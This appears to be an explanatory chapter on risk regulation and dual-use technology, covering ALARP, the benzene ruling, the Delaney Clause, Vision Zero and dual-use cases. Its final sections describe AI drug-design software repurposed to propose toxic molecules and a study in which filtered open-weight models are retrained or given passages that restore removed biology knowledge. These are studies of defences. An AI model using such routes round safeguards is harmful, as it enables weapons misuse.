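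### "As low as reasonably practicable"

British law mostly requires employers to keep risks "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The meaning of this rule comes largely from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about whether a mine owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. Lord Justice Asquith compared the test to a pair of scales, with the risk on one side and the money, time and trouble of averting it on the other. The owner may refuse a precaution only by showing that the burden is in "gross disproportion" to the risk. *Legislation and proportionality*, an article in SHP, a trade magazine for safety professionals, notes that *Edwards* was a personal-injury claim, not a criminal case, and predates the modern health and safety act. The Health and Safety Executive nevertheless treats it as the key case.

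*Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), from the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives numerical bands for one person's risk of death. A risk above 1 in 1,000 a year for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, is normally intolerable whatever the benefits. Below about 1 in a million a year, HSE regards the risk as broadly acceptable and seldom asks for further reductions. Between these levels, the risk is tolerable only if it is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

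Suppose a factory has 500 workers, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying in an accident there each year. New equipment would cut that chance to 1 in 50,000 for 20 years. Over that period, the expected number of deaths would be 500 × 20 ÷ 10,000 = 1 without the equipment and 500 × 20 ÷ 50,000 = 0.2 with it, so the equipment would prevent 0.8 expected deaths.

HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* puts the cost to society of a fatal injury at £2,264,000 in 2025 prices. About three-quarters of this is for the loss of life itself, and the rest is for lost production, insurance and other expenses. The benefit is then 0.8 × £2,264,000, or about £1.8 million, which is £181 per worker per year.

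The employer must pay more than that, because an employer is excused only if the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. HSE has no formula for how much more. Its nuclear inspectors took one rule of thumb from a 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B power station. Under that rule, costs may be up to three times the benefits for risks to workers. For risks to the public, the factor is 2 when the risk is low and 10 when it is high. With a factor of 3, the employer in the example would have to spend up to about £5.4 million.

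| Cost of the equipment | Cost divided by benefit | Must the employer buy it? |
|---|---|---|
| £1.5 million | 0.8 | Yes, since it is worth more than it costs |
| £4 million | 2.2 | Yes, since the cost is higher than the benefit but not grossly so |
| £6 million | 3.3 | Not on these figures, but the margin is thin |
| £20 million | 11.0 | No |

A cost of £6 million is only slightly above the £5.4 million limit, so it does not give the employer a compelling case for refusing. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* warns that some inputs may be uncertain by a factor of three or more. If the workers' present risk were really 1 in 5,000, the equipment would prevent 1.8 expected deaths and the limit would rise to about £12.2 million. The employer could still refuse to spend £20 million. The example also leaves out non-fatal injuries, which would raise the limit, and discounting. Discounting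 the benefits at 1.5% a year, the most that HSE's checklist allows, would lower the limit from £5.4 million to about £4.7 million.

HSE does not consider an employer's ability to pay, so a poor employer has the same duty as any other. Most employers never do such a calculation, though. Inspectors usually compare a workplace with established good practice, and an employer cannot use a calculation to justify doing less.

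Calculations of this kind give little weight to rare disasters. HSE's checklist gives the example of a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people and injure 340, with a chance of 1 in 100,000 a year over 25 years. At 2003 prices, the expected harm is valued at only £9,283. Even with a factor of 10, the company would have to spend no more than about £93,000 to remove the danger. HSE thinks that many deaths at once should count for more than the same number spread over separate accidents, and the large factor is a rough way to allow for this. Whether the factor is large enough depends heavily on the 1 in 100,000 estimate, and there are few past explosions to check it against.

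### The benzene case

A dispute over benzene, a chemical found in petrol and solvents, raised the question of whether regulators must prove that an exposure is dangerous or industry must prove that it is safe. Studies had linked high exposures to leukaemia, but there was little evidence about low ones. In 1978 the U.S. Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the limit for workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Its policy was to presume that a cancer-causing substance had no safe level unless somebody proved otherwise, and to set the lowest limit that industry could manage. Industry groups challenged the limit, and in 1980 the U.S. Supreme Court struck it down by five votes to four.

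The five justices did not agree on a reason. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for four of them, noted that the law authorised standards "reasonably necessary or appropriate to provide safe or healthful employment", so OSHA first had to find that workplaces were unsafe. He wrote that "safe" is not the equivalent of "risk-free", and that a workplace is unsafe only if it poses a significant risk of harm. OSHA had made no finding of significant risk. It had also not fully applied its own belief that no exposure is safe, which would have required limits below 1 part per million wherever an industry could achieve them.

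Stevens gave two examples of what "significant" meant, in a part of the opinion that only three justices supported. If a drink of chlorinated water carried a one in a billion chance of fatal cancer, he wrote, the risk clearly could not be significant. If regularly breathing petrol vapour that was 2% benzene carried a one in a thousand chance of death, a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first is for a single drink and the second is for repeated exposure. Someone who had five such drinks a day for 70 years would face a total risk of about 1 in 7,800.

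On that scale, the risk from benzene looked closer to significant than the outcome suggests. An industry witness had testified that existing exposures would cause at most two deaths every six years among 30,000 workers. That is 1 in 90,000 per worker per year, or about 1 in 2,000 over a 45-year working life, half of Stevens's one in a thousand. OSHA might have argued that even this risk was significant, but it declined to rely on the estimate and instead applied its policy that no level was safe.

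Justice Thurgood Marshall dissented, joined by three other justices. He argued that the law did not require a "significant" risk and that Stevens had made up that requirement. Nobody could calculate the risk at low doses from the available evidence, and Marshall thought Congress had left such decisions to OSHA. In his view, requiring proof first would place the burden of medical uncertainty on the workers the law was meant to protect.

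Stevens had tried to address this concern. He wrote that OSHA did not need scientific certainty, could make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them, and did not have to wait for deaths. OSHA later did the analysis and adopted the limit of 1 part per million in 1987. This showed that a regulator could meet the burden, as Stevens had said, but workers bore the risk during the nine years that the stricter limit was delayed.

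ALARP requires the employer to show that a precaution's cost would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit, while the benzene ruling requires the regulator to show that the risk is significant. When evidence is scarce, whoever has the burden of proof is likely to lose, so who has that burden can matter more than the exact number in the rule.

### Who bears the risk?

A calculation of total costs and benefits can show a net benefit even when some people take the risk and others get the gain. Hansson objects that this adds up everyone's harms and benefits as if they all belonged to one person. Someone who chooses surgery bears its dangers and gets the cure, but a family living beside a waste dump bears a danger so that people elsewhere can get rid of their rubbish. The legal scholar Gregory Keating (2018), in *Is Cost-Benefit Analysis the Only Game in Town?*, connects this objection with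 the "separateness of persons", the idea that a gain to one person does not cancel a loss to another.

The expected number of deaths doesn't show how the risk is divided among workers. Suppose all the danger in the factory of 500 falls on the 20 workers who clean the tanks. The expected number of deaths over 20 years is still 1, but each cleaner now has a 1 in 400 chance of dying each year. If the new equipment again prevented 0.8 deaths, the calculation would still give £5.4 million.

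A risk may be more acceptable when people consent to it. A factory cleaner who understands the danger and takes the job for its pay has less reason to complain than a child who lives next door. But consent works poorly for risks that spread. The factory's chimney may expose a whole region to the danger, and if every resident had a veto, a single refusal could close the factory.

Compensation is another possible reply. Economists often call a project worthwhile if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, but, as Fischhoff points out, this test doesn't require the winners to pay anything. Actual payment would be fairer, although extra pay does little for a worker who dies. Dangerous jobs might be expected to pay higher wages, but Otway and Cohen found that larger American coal mines in the 1960s generally paid more than smaller ones even though they had fewer accidents, and that guides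 to setting industrial wages attributed at most a tenth of pay to danger.

Regulators can instead limit the risk to each individual, as HSE does. The cleaners' risk of 1 in 400 is well above HSE's limit of 1 in 1,000 for workers, so the employer would have to act whatever the total. Fischhoff objects that such limits ignore what each person gains. They treat a plant worker who chose a cheap house near the gate the same as a child whose parents could not afford to move when the plant arrived.

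Hansson and Fischhoff both want the people who bear a risk to benefit from it. Hansson would allow people to impose a risk on someone only as part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Road traffic might qualify, since most people who endanger others by driving also benefit from travel. Fischhoff proposes that a technology is acceptable if its benefits outweigh its risks for every member of society. He concedes that nobody could interview everyone affected, and would settle for the trade-offs that most people would accept if they understood them. This makes the rule workable, but it gives less protection to people who would have refused.

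## What happens when a rule demands zero risk?

In the benzene case, four justices refused to read "safe" as "risk-free", and ALARP lets an employer stop adding precautions when the next one would cost far too much. Some rules set no such stopping point. An American law bans food additives that cause cancer in animals, however small the dose, and Sweden's parliament has set a goal of no deaths or serious injuries on the roads. Courts can enforce the American ban, but nobody breaks the law by missing the Swedish goal.

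### The Delaney Clause

In 1958 Congress passed a law on food additives that included a clause named after James Delaney, a congressman from New York. The clause forbids the U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve any additive it finds to cause cancer in people or animals. Congress passed a nearly identical clause for dyes in 1960. For other kinds of harm, the FDA asks whether there is "a reasonable certainty of no harm", and it can consider the dose, the likely exposure and the margin of safety. For cancer, its scientists decide only whether the substance causes the disease.

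Congress had two good reasons for being so strict about dyes. Arthur Flemming, the secretary of health, testified that nobody knew how to set a safe dose for a substance that causes cancer. He promised to ask Congress for more discretion if scientists ever learned how. Dyes also seemed easy to give up. Delaney told a hearing that they had no value "except so-called eye appeal".

Advances in science soon extended the clause to far more products than Congress had expected. According to the cosmetics industry, scientists in 1958 knew of four substances that caused cancer in humans. By 1978 they knew of 37, plus more than 500 that caused cancer in animals. Chemists also learned to detect much smaller traces. This mattered most for substances that get into food by accident, such as chemicals that seep out of a plastic bottle, but also for drugs given to farm animals. *Stretching Delaney Till It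 Breaks* (Regulation, 1985) describes an exception that lets farmers use a cancer-causing drug if inspectors can find no residue of it. Suppose beef contains one part per billion of such a drug. It passes if the laboratory cannot detect less than one part per million, but fails once the laboratory buys an instrument that can detect one part per billion, although the beef is no more dangerous.

Public demand kept saccharin on the American market. In 1977 the FDA proposed to ban it because rats fed a diet of 5% saccharin had developed bladder tumours. It was then the only low-calorie sweetener sold in the country, and dieters and people with diabetes protested. Within months Congress blocked the ban and required a warning label instead, and it kept renewing the block. In 2000 it dropped the label, after government scientists concluded that the rats' tumours arose in a way that probably does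 not occur in people.

The FDA also tried to create a general exception for tiny risks. In 1986 it approved two cosmetic dyes, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, that had caused cancer in laboratory animals. A panel of government scientists had estimated a user's lifetime cancer risk at no more than one in 19 billion for the orange dye and one in nine million for the red. The consumer group Public Citizen sued. In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), the D.C. Circuit judges agreed that these risks were trivial. Eating one peanut every 250 days with the permitted level of aflatoxin, a poison from mould, would carry about nine times the risk of the red dye. But the judges ruled, "with some reluctance", that Congress had allowed no exception for trivial risks and that only Congress could add one.

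A risk that is trivial for each person can still add up across a country. If all of the roughly 240 million Americans of the time had faced the worst-case risk, the orange dye would have caused an expected 0.01 or so cancers over their lifetimes, and the red dye about 27. The FDA wanted to treat any lifetime risk below one in a million as trivial, which would have allowed up to 240 cancers for each substance that everybody used. The real numbers would probably have been much lower, because the panel had made cautious assumptions and not everybody wears make-up.

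The clause had an odder effect on pesticides. Fresh tomatoes could lawfully carry a small residue of a cancer-causing pesticide, but making tomato paste removes water and concentrates the residue. Once the residue exceeded the limit for fresh tomatoes, the law treated it as a food additive and the clause banned it. In 1992 another appeals court also refused to allow an exception for trivial risks. In 1996 Congress removed pesticide residues from the clause and applied a single standard, a reasonable certainty of no harm, to both fresh and processed food.

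### Red No. 3

The clause still covers dyes, and in January 2025 the FDA used it to ban Red No. 3, which the agency itself considered safe. The dye gives sweets, icing and maraschino cherries a bright cherry colour. In 1987 scientists published two lifetime studies of rats that ate it. Shaheen's *Red Flags for Red 3* reports that the dye made up to 1% of the food in one study and up to 4% in the other, and that male rats on the 4% diet developed significantly more thyroid tumours. For a person who eats 1.5 kg of food a day, 4% would be 60 grams of dye. The FDA's highest estimate of actual consumption is about 0.0175 grams a day for a 70 kg person.

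The FDA was uncomfortable with the case of Red No. 3 from the start. Soon after the 1989 scare over Alar, a chemical used on apples, Commissioner Frank Young told a congressional hearing that the dye illustrated the clause's "terrible problem", according to the Pink Sheet's *FDA's Young on Delaney*. Young considered the dye safe, but a strict reading of the law seemed to require treating it as unsafe. In 1990 the FDA ended its use in cosmetics and in medicines for the skin, but still allowed it in food and in medicines that people swallow.

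In 2022 the Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI), a consumer group, and 23 other organisations and scientists petitioned the FDA to ban the dye's remaining uses. The agency's order, in the Federal Register (2025), explains why the rat tumours are weak evidence of a risk to people. The dye appears to cause them by raising a hormone that stimulates the thyroid, and rodents are much more sensitive to this than humans. Mice, gerbils, dogs and female rats did not get the tumours. Studies in humans have found no consistent effect on the hormone. The highest dose that had no effect on the male rats' thyroid hormones was about 140 times the FDA's highest estimate of human intake.

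The FDA concluded that Red No. 3 meets the ordinary standard of reasonable certainty of no harm, but that the agency had to ban the dye "as a matter of law". In announcing the ban, the FDA (2025) said that claims of a risk to people "are not supported by the available scientific information". Coneski and Rainer (2025), in *Does the Delaney Clause Interfere With FDA's Science-Based Decision-Making?*, argue that Congress should rewrite the clause so that the agency can consider all the evidence. They work for a law firm that advises the food industry, but the FDA reads the science on this dye the same way.

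The petitioners see the history differently. CSPI's *FDA finally bans cancer-causing food dye* says that the FDA promised to remove the dye from food as well, but did nothing for 33 years after pressure from the maraschino cherry industry. CSPI's *Request for immediate action on the color additive petition* (2024) adds that the agency missed a 180-day deadline for answering the petition, which the group describes as "not legally or scientifically complex". On this view, a plain rule is valuable because it leaves officials and lobbyists little to argue about. If the law had required proof of a significant risk to people, companies could have disputed every estimate.

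Even with a plain rule, 35 years passed between the cosmetics ban and the food ban. But the rule did decide the outcome, because the petitioners needed to show only that the dye causes cancer in an animal, which the FDA had already accepted. Under a rule based on risk, they would have lost. Whether this counts for or against the clause depends on how much one trusts the FDA's risk estimates. If officials underestimate risks when industry presses them, a rule that ignores their estimates will sometimes save lives, but it will also ban some harmless dyes.

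The ban takes effect on 15 January 2027 for food and on 18 January 2028 for medicines. Companies may still sell food they coloured before the deadline. *Costly branding rethink* (Hyslop, 2026) describes the cost to American bakers of new recipes and packaging. The European Union, Australia and New Zealand still allow the dye in some foods. Shaheen expects manufacturers to challenge the ban and ask for an exception for trivial risks, because in 2024 the U.S. Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies on what unclear laws mean. That change may not help manufacturers much, since the judges in 1987 had already rejected the FDA's reading of the law and relied on their own.

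The FDA used the clause again in November 2026, when it withdrew approval for methylene chloride, a solvent, in inks for marking fruit and vegetables (*FDA Revokes Authorizations for Certain Chemicals Used in Food Color Additives*, Food Safety Magazine, 2026). But consumer groups complain that technicalities could still let carcinogens into food (Zimmerman, *FDA revokes authorization of some chemicals used in food dye production*, 2026).

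### Vision Zero

In 1997 Sweden's parliament adopted Vision Zero, the goal that eventually nobody should be killed or seriously injured in road traffic. It does not cover minor injuries or damage to cars. Sweden could end road deaths immediately by closing its roads, just as the FDA can end any risk from a dye by banning it. But Swedes want to keep driving, so zero has to be a long-term goal rather than an immediate requirement.

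Vision Zero gives much more responsibility to the people who design roads and vehicles. Suppose a tired driver drifts across the centre line and hits an oncoming lorry. Traditionally, investigators would blame the driver and might recommend a campaign against driving while tired. Under Vision Zero, drivers must still obey the rules, but the road authority also has to ask why a moment's inattention could be fatal. Since people will always make mistakes, designers should make sure the human body can survive the resulting crashes.

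Following this approach, Sweden put a barrier down the middle of many rural roads and laid out three lanes, with the middle lane switching direction every few kilometres so that drivers on each side can overtake. These "2+1" roads prevent most head-on collisions. At junctions, Sweden built roundabouts, which slow vehicles down and make any collision happen at a shallower angle. Towns lowered speed limits to 30 km/h where cars mix with pedestrians. A car at 50 km/h has 2.8 times the kinetic energy it has at 30. Crews also cleared boulders and trees from roadsides or put up rails in front of them.

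Road deaths in Sweden fell 59%, from 541 in 1997 to 221 in 2019, although the population grew. It is hard to say how much of this fall was due to Vision Zero. Deaths had already fallen from about 1,300 a year around 1970. After 1997 they fell slowly at first, to 471 in 2007, when the government had aimed for fewer than 270. Britain, which started with a similar death rate and had no such national goal, cut its deaths by 51% between 1997 and 2019. Safer cars and better medical care helped both countries. But roads take years to rebuild, so one would expect a slow start even if the policy worked.

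The evidence for particular measures is better. The 2+1 design cuts deaths by around 80% on the roads that use it. Sweden first tried it on a road with an unusually bad record, which would probably have improved somewhat by chance, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large fall across many roads. The remaining question is whether Sweden would have built so many of these roads without the goal. The barriers met considerable scepticism at first, and a government content with a gradual decline in deaths might have given up on them.

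Critics say that the goal is unattainable and that aiming for something unreachable is irrational. *The Vision Zero Handbook* (Edvardsson Björnberg, Hansson and colleagues, 2023) argues that experience has repeatedly shown that the approach reduces deaths and serious injuries. It adds that announcing the goal is not enough, and that the goal works when people treat every serious accident as a failure that must not happen again. This is a fair answer to the charge of irrationality, because a goal can be useful without being reached, as long as people can get closer to it and can tell whether they have.

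A target above zero can also mislead workers. If a company had five serious injuries last year and aims for at most two this year, each worker may conclude that one injury is acceptable. A target of zero avoids this, but it can tempt managers to hide injuries. This is less of a danger with road deaths, which are hard to hide.

The objection about cost is harder to answer. The Norwegian road-safety researcher Rune Elvik argued in 1999 that an all-out effort to eliminate road deaths could increase deaths overall, because it would take money from other ways of saving lives. Suppose a barrier on a quiet road would prevent one death over its lifetime, and a hospital could prevent three by spending the same money on heart patients. A government that takes zero literally would build the barrier. Defenders can point out that Vision Zero sets no date for reaching zero and lets governments start with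 the cheapest measures, and most countries still have plenty of cheap measures to take. But this flexibility means that Vision Zero gives little guidance on when to stop, and governments that adopt it still need to compare costs with benefits.

### Is it a mistake to prefer zero?

Zero-risk bias is the tendency to prefer eliminating a small risk to making a bigger reduction in a larger one. In 1993 Jonathan Baron, Rajeev Gowda and Howard Kunreuther published a survey about two imaginary waste sites, one causing eight cases of cancer a year and the other four. Respondents ranked three cleanup plans. Two plans each prevented six cases a year. The third prevented only five, but these included all four at the second site. About 42% of respondents ranked this plan above at least one of the others, although it would leave one more person with cancer every year.

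If the figures are reliable and the plans cost the same, this preference is a mistake. The third plan reduces cancer cases at one site to zero, but seven people a year still get cancer, compared with six under the other plans.

The preference for zero risk is more reasonable when nobody knows the size of the risk. The smaller site might really be causing 40 cases a year, and clearing it removes the danger whatever the true number is. This was roughly Flemming's argument for the Delaney Clause. It works only if the risk being eliminated is less well understood than the one being left alone. Eliminating a hazard can also save the cost of guarding against it, since a site with no waste needs no fence, inspector or annual water test. Insisting on zero also makes sense when the product is worth little, as Congress thought dyes were. Proposals to ban superintelligent AI also aim to eliminate risk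 by giving up the product, but the people who want to build it expect enormous benefits.

Even when a ban eliminates the named hazard, people usually replace the banned product with something else. The judges in the 1987 dye case noticed that the Delaney Clause could therefore make cosmetics more dangerous. A manufacturer that cannot use a dye with a one in 20 million risk of cancer may switch to one that is poisonous in another way and carries a one in 10 million risk. The clause does not cover the second dye because it does not cause cancer. As far as the judges could tell, nobody had pointed this out to Congress.

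Sweeteners show how hard it can be to know whether a substitute is safer. The United States banned cyclamate around 1970 over fears of cancer, so many Americans switched to saccharin, which the FDA then tried to ban too. Canada restricted saccharin in 1977 but still allowed cyclamate as a table sweetener. At least one country was probably steering people towards the riskier sweetener.

Regulators can sometimes predict which other risks a rule will increase. American airlines let parents hold a child under two on their lap, and in severe turbulence or a crash the child can be thrown across the cabin. In 2005 the FAA decided not to require a separate safety seat for these children. Parents would have had to buy another ticket, and some would have driven instead. Since driving is far more dangerous than flying, the agency expected the rule to save a few children in the air and kill more on the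 roads.

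## Can a tool's useful properties be separated from its dangerous ones?

Banning a dye removes the product along with the risk. Designers would usually rather keep the product and remove only what makes it dangerous, which Hansson recommends as the first step in safe design. This is not always possible, because the property that makes a product useful may also make it dangerous. The problem is hardest with dual use, where the same tool, material or body of knowledge can serve both beneficial and harmful ends, because some users may want to cause harm.

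### What counts as dual use?

In arms control, "dual use" has a narrower meaning. The US National Research Council's *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004) says it refers to technologies intended for civilian use that also have military uses. The expert committee behind the report worried about terrorists as well as armies, so it also described a "dual use dilemma", in which the same biotechnology can improve human life or help somebody spread disease on purpose. The UK Parliament's briefing note *The Dual-Use Dilemma* (2009) explains that this is a dilemma because nobody is sure how to prevent the misuse without also losing the benefits.

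Definitions this broad make almost everything dual use. In *A Note on the Definition of "Dual Use"*, the philosopher John Forge (2009) points out that scissors can stab people and that nails and mobile phones can become parts of a bomb. A label that covers all of these doesn't help a government decide what to control. Forge therefore limits it to things whose main purpose is not weaponry but which carry a high enough risk of helping somebody design or produce a weapon, or a great enough threat of being used in an improvised one.

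According to Forge, a threat requires a group that intends the harm, so the same object can be dual use in one place and not in another. Scissors, for example, become dual use at airport security and stop being dual use after baggage claim. Australia and Saudi Arabia regulate the fertiliser ammonium nitrate because people have made bombs with it. Forge assumes that nobody in Iceland is planning a car bombing, so the fertiliser would not be dual use there.

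This definition suits a regulator, but if something becomes dual use only when somebody intends to misuse it, the label may come too late to help. The definition also leaves out things people first made for a bad purpose and later used for a good one, which Forge calls "reverse dual use". Changing Lanes' *Mustard Gas, Dynamite, Leaded Gasoline, and A.I* (2024), a newsletter essay, says mustard gas never had any purpose except destruction. Yet in the 1940s doctors turned its close chemical relatives, the nitrogen mustards, into the first chemotherapy drugs. The broad meaning works better for asking whether use and danger can be separated, because the answer depends on the thing itself, not on who is threatening whom.

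### The inseparability argument

Some people think that such a separation is impossible in principle. Their argument has three steps:

1. A tool is useful because it gives people the power to change something in the world, for example by cutting it, heating it or moving it.
2. That power does not depend on the user's purpose. A knife that cuts meat also cuts people.
3. So nobody can remove the power to harm without removing the use.

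Anna and Ben's kettle would be much safer if it switched off at 40°C, but the water would be too cool to make tea.

The first two steps are hard to deny, but the conclusion follows only if the harm depends on the same property as the use, in the same form and to the same degree. Sometimes it does, but in other cases the harm requires much more of the property than the use does, or comes from something else in the product.

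### When one property does both jobs

A knife's edge is the standard example of a property that is both useful and dangerous. An edge too blunt to cut a finger will not cut a tomato either. Heat is similar, since a flame too cool to burn someone would also be too cool to cook with.

A kitchen knife can be made less dangerous and still be useful, because its long point is mostly useful for stabbing. In 2005 three British emergency doctors proposed ending the sale of long, pointed kitchen knives. They had asked ten chefs, none of whom thought the long point essential. A knife with a rounded end cuts vegetables just as well. An attacker could still slash somebody with its edge, but it would be much harder to drive deep into a body.

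Designers can also exploit physical differences between the thing they want to cut and the person they want to protect. Doctors remove plaster casts with a saw whose blade swings rapidly back and forth through a small angle. The blade cuts the hard plaster because the plaster stays still, while soft skin moves with the blade and is usually unhurt. A butcher's knife can't be made safe this way, because the meat it has to cut is too similar to human flesh.

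Some table saws send a weak electrical signal through the blade and stop it within milliseconds if a finger touches it. Wet wood can also trigger the mechanism, so the owner can switch it off. The mechanism therefore works well against carelessness but can't stop an owner who wants to hurt someone with the saw.

### Dynamite

The history of dynamite shows that preventing accidents can make misuse easier. Nitroglycerin is a powerful explosive that can go off without warning, and in 1864 it killed Emil Nobel, whose brother Alfred was trying to make it stable. Alfred found that a soft earth made of fossilised algae soaked up nitroglycerin and made it much safer to handle. He patented the mixture as dynamite in 1867.

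Dynamite's stability saved the lives of miners and tunnel builders, but it also made explosives far safer for soldiers and assassins to use. A bomber could now carry a bomb across a city with much less risk of dying on the way. Changing Lanes credits dynamite with helping the Prussians destroy French fortified positions in 1870 and with setting off a wave of political murders that lasted until the First World War. Dynamite was not the only cause of either, since the Prussians also had better artillery and many assassins of the period used guns or knives.

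Designers can often prevent accidents, in which a device does something its user does not want, by giving the user more control. But more control also makes deliberate misuse easier, because the device then does what a user who intends harm wants. Anyone who claims that a technology has become safer should therefore specify whether they mean safer from accidents or from misuse.

### When the harm takes more than the use

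Power reactors and uranium bombs use the same element, but bombs need a higher share of the atoms that split readily. These atoms make up about 0.7% of natural uranium, 3% to 5% of the uranium in most reactor fuel, and typically about 90% of the uranium in bombs. Ordinary reactor fuel cannot cause a nuclear explosion, so the third step of the argument fails in this case, and a country can have nuclear electricity without the bomb. However, a plant that enriches uranium for reactors could go on to enrich it for weapons, so the plant's useful and dangerous capabilities cannot be separated as the fuel's can.

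In 1946 the American government asked a group of consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal and including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, how the world could keep atomic energy peaceful. The Acheson-Lilienthal report concluded that the paths to peaceful and military uses were "in much of their course interchangeable and interdependent". If each country ran its own plants and promised not to make bombs, inspectors would have to work out what the owners intended, and the consultants did not believe that this would work.

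The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed that an international authority should own the uranium mines and the most dangerous plants. Countries could keep activities that did not lead quickly to a bomb, such as medical research. Any country that ran its own enrichment plant would be breaking the rules, whatever it claimed the plant was for. This would make violations easier to detect, because lying about a plant's purpose is easier than hiding who operates such a large building. Other countries would then have time to respond before that country had a weapon.

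The Soviet Union opposed the version that the United States took to the United Nations, and the plan was never adopted. Since 1970 the Non-Proliferation Treaty has relied on the arrangement that the consultants distrusted, in which countries run their own plants and inspectors check them. The danger they foresaw materialized in 1974, when India, which never joined the treaty, tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Still, only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than many people expected in the 1960s. Inspection is probably part of the reason, along with military alliances that reduced countries' need for their own weapons.

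Governments found it even harder to separate nitrogen's peaceful uses from its military ones. Fertilisers and most explosives both need nitrogen in a chemically usable form. Shortly before the First World War, the German chemists Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch learned to make ammonia from the nitrogen in air on an industrial scale. When the British blockade cut off Germany's imports of natural nitrate from Chile, the new ammonia plants supplied the munitions factories and helped Germany keep fighting. After the war the French wanted the plants closed. Bosch persuaded them to leave the plants open in return for the process, and France built its own ammonia plant at Toulouse.

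Closing the German ammonia plants would have weakened the country's harvests as well as its army. By common estimates, fertiliser made from synthetic ammonia now grows the food of nearly half the world's people, so the world can't give it up. Governments can more easily separate the useful from the dangerous at a later stage, when factories turn ammonia into particular products. Some let the public buy ammonium nitrate only in diluted forms, which still work as fertiliser but are harder to turn into a bomb.

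### When the harm is a side effect

A product's usefulness can be completely separated from its danger when the danger comes from an ingredient the product doesn't need. From the 1830s, matches that would light on any rough surface contained white phosphorus, whose fumes gave factory workers "phossy jaw", a disease in which the jawbone rotted. By the 1850s Swedish manufacturers were selling safety matches, with the much less toxic red phosphorus on the side of the box, and in 1898 two French chemists patented a safer mixture for matches that would still light anywhere.

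Many manufacturers kept using white phosphorus anyway, because it was cheap and the matches sold well. Several European countries agreed to ban it in 1906, and the United States taxed it out of the market from 1913. The new matches did not poison the people who made them, but an arsonist could use them as easily as the old ones.

Leaded petrol also had an alternative. In 1921 Thomas Midgley, a chemist at General Motors, found that adding lead stopped "knocking", in which fuel ignites too early and damages the engine. He had already shown that ethanol would work too. Changing Lanes argues that the company chose lead because it could not patent ethanol. Profit surely mattered, but ethanol also had a practical drawback. A few millilitres of the lead compound were enough for a gallon of petrol, while ethanol had to make up a large share of the fuel. Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors, said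 American farmers could not grow enough grain for it.

Alice Hamilton, a Harvard doctor who studied industrial poisons, warned in 1925 that leaded petrol was a danger to public health. Yet countries began to phase it out only in the 1970s and did not finish until 2021. Some refiners replaced the lead with more benzene and similar compounds, until regulators limited benzene too. Removing the harmful ingredient took about half a century for matches and about a century for petrol, even though people knew how to do it, because those who profited from the ingredient were seldom the ones it poisoned.

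### Can knowledge be made safe?

Dangerous uses are harder to remove from knowledge than from a product, because knowledge has no ingredient to replace. The National Research Council committee noted that many methods for making vaccines from weakened viruses could also have offensive uses. It concluded that nobody can draw a line in advance between legitimate basic research and research that a government should prohibit.

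The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, judges work by its purpose, banning the development of biological weapons but allowing research for peaceful or protective ends. Purposes are easy to hide, however. The Soviet Union helped to sponsor the treaty and then ran a secret weapons programme behind a civilian front. By the early 1990s, more than 60,000 people were working on Soviet biological weapons.

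Forge wants controls as early as possible in the path from research to weapon. A government that fails to stop one sale of fertiliser can still stop the next, but it can't take back knowledge of how to make a weapon once people have it. This is a strong reason to act early, but it conflicts with the committee's point, because early controls prevent the most harm if they have the right target, and nobody can be sure what that is at such an early stage.

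In 2022 scientists at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company, gave a clear example of knowledge whose useful and dangerous applications cannot be separated. They used AI software to design possible medicines, and the software predicted which molecules would be poisonous so that they could avoid them. As an experiment, they reversed this preference. Within hours the software had proposed thousands of molecules that it predicted would be highly toxic, including some known chemical weapons. The scientists made none of them, and producing such a substance is much harder than identifying it. But they did not need to add a dangerous ability to the software, because the predictions it used to avoid poisons could also be used to find them.

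### Leaving things out of an AI model's training

Language models learn from text, so one way to keep a model from knowing something is to remove the relevant text before training. This matters most for open-weight models. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone can then download the model and retrain it. Retraining usually undoes safeguards that developers added at the end of training, often within a few hundred steps.

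*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether removing the text before training would have a longer-lasting effect. The researchers trained several models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), each with 6.9 billion weights, which is small by current standards. One model learned from all the text. For the others, the researchers first searched for documents containing at least two terms from a long list connected with dangerous biology. The strictest filter dropped every such document, about 8% of the main collection and 9% of a smaller one used at the end of training. A milder version used a second program to check the suspicious documents in the smaller collection and keep the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

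The researchers then asked the models biology questions that are harmless in themselves but might be useful to a weapon-maker. On the original test, always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%, against 25% for guessing at random. So the researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and also made a version in which the model could not compare the answers. On that version, the filtered models did about as well as chance. On unrelated subjects, they did about as well as the unfiltered model.

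The filtered models also resisted retraining much better than models with other safeguards. The researchers retrained them for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of biology text the filter was meant to remove, and they still did not match the unfiltered model. O'Brien and colleagues concede that an attacker who can run 100 steps can probably run many more. They think the main obstacle may be getting good text, since the texts and questions for the test reportedly cost more than $200,000 to produce.

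Filtering had a serious weakness, though, because a filtered model could still answer the questions if somebody gave it a passage containing the answer, as a search engine might. Another safeguard, which scrambles how a model processes harmful topics, prevented this, but no combination of safeguards stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the passages. Filtering also doesn't seem to prevent bad behaviour that takes no specialist knowledge, such as abusive language. The experiment used small models and multiple-choice questions, so it provides little evidence about whether a more capable model could work out the missing facts.

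The filter also separated one subject from others, which is easier than separating good uses of a subject from bad ones. A historian would lose nothing by using the filtered model, but a virologist developing a vaccine would lose some of the same knowledge a terrorist would, so the inseparability argument still holds within virology.

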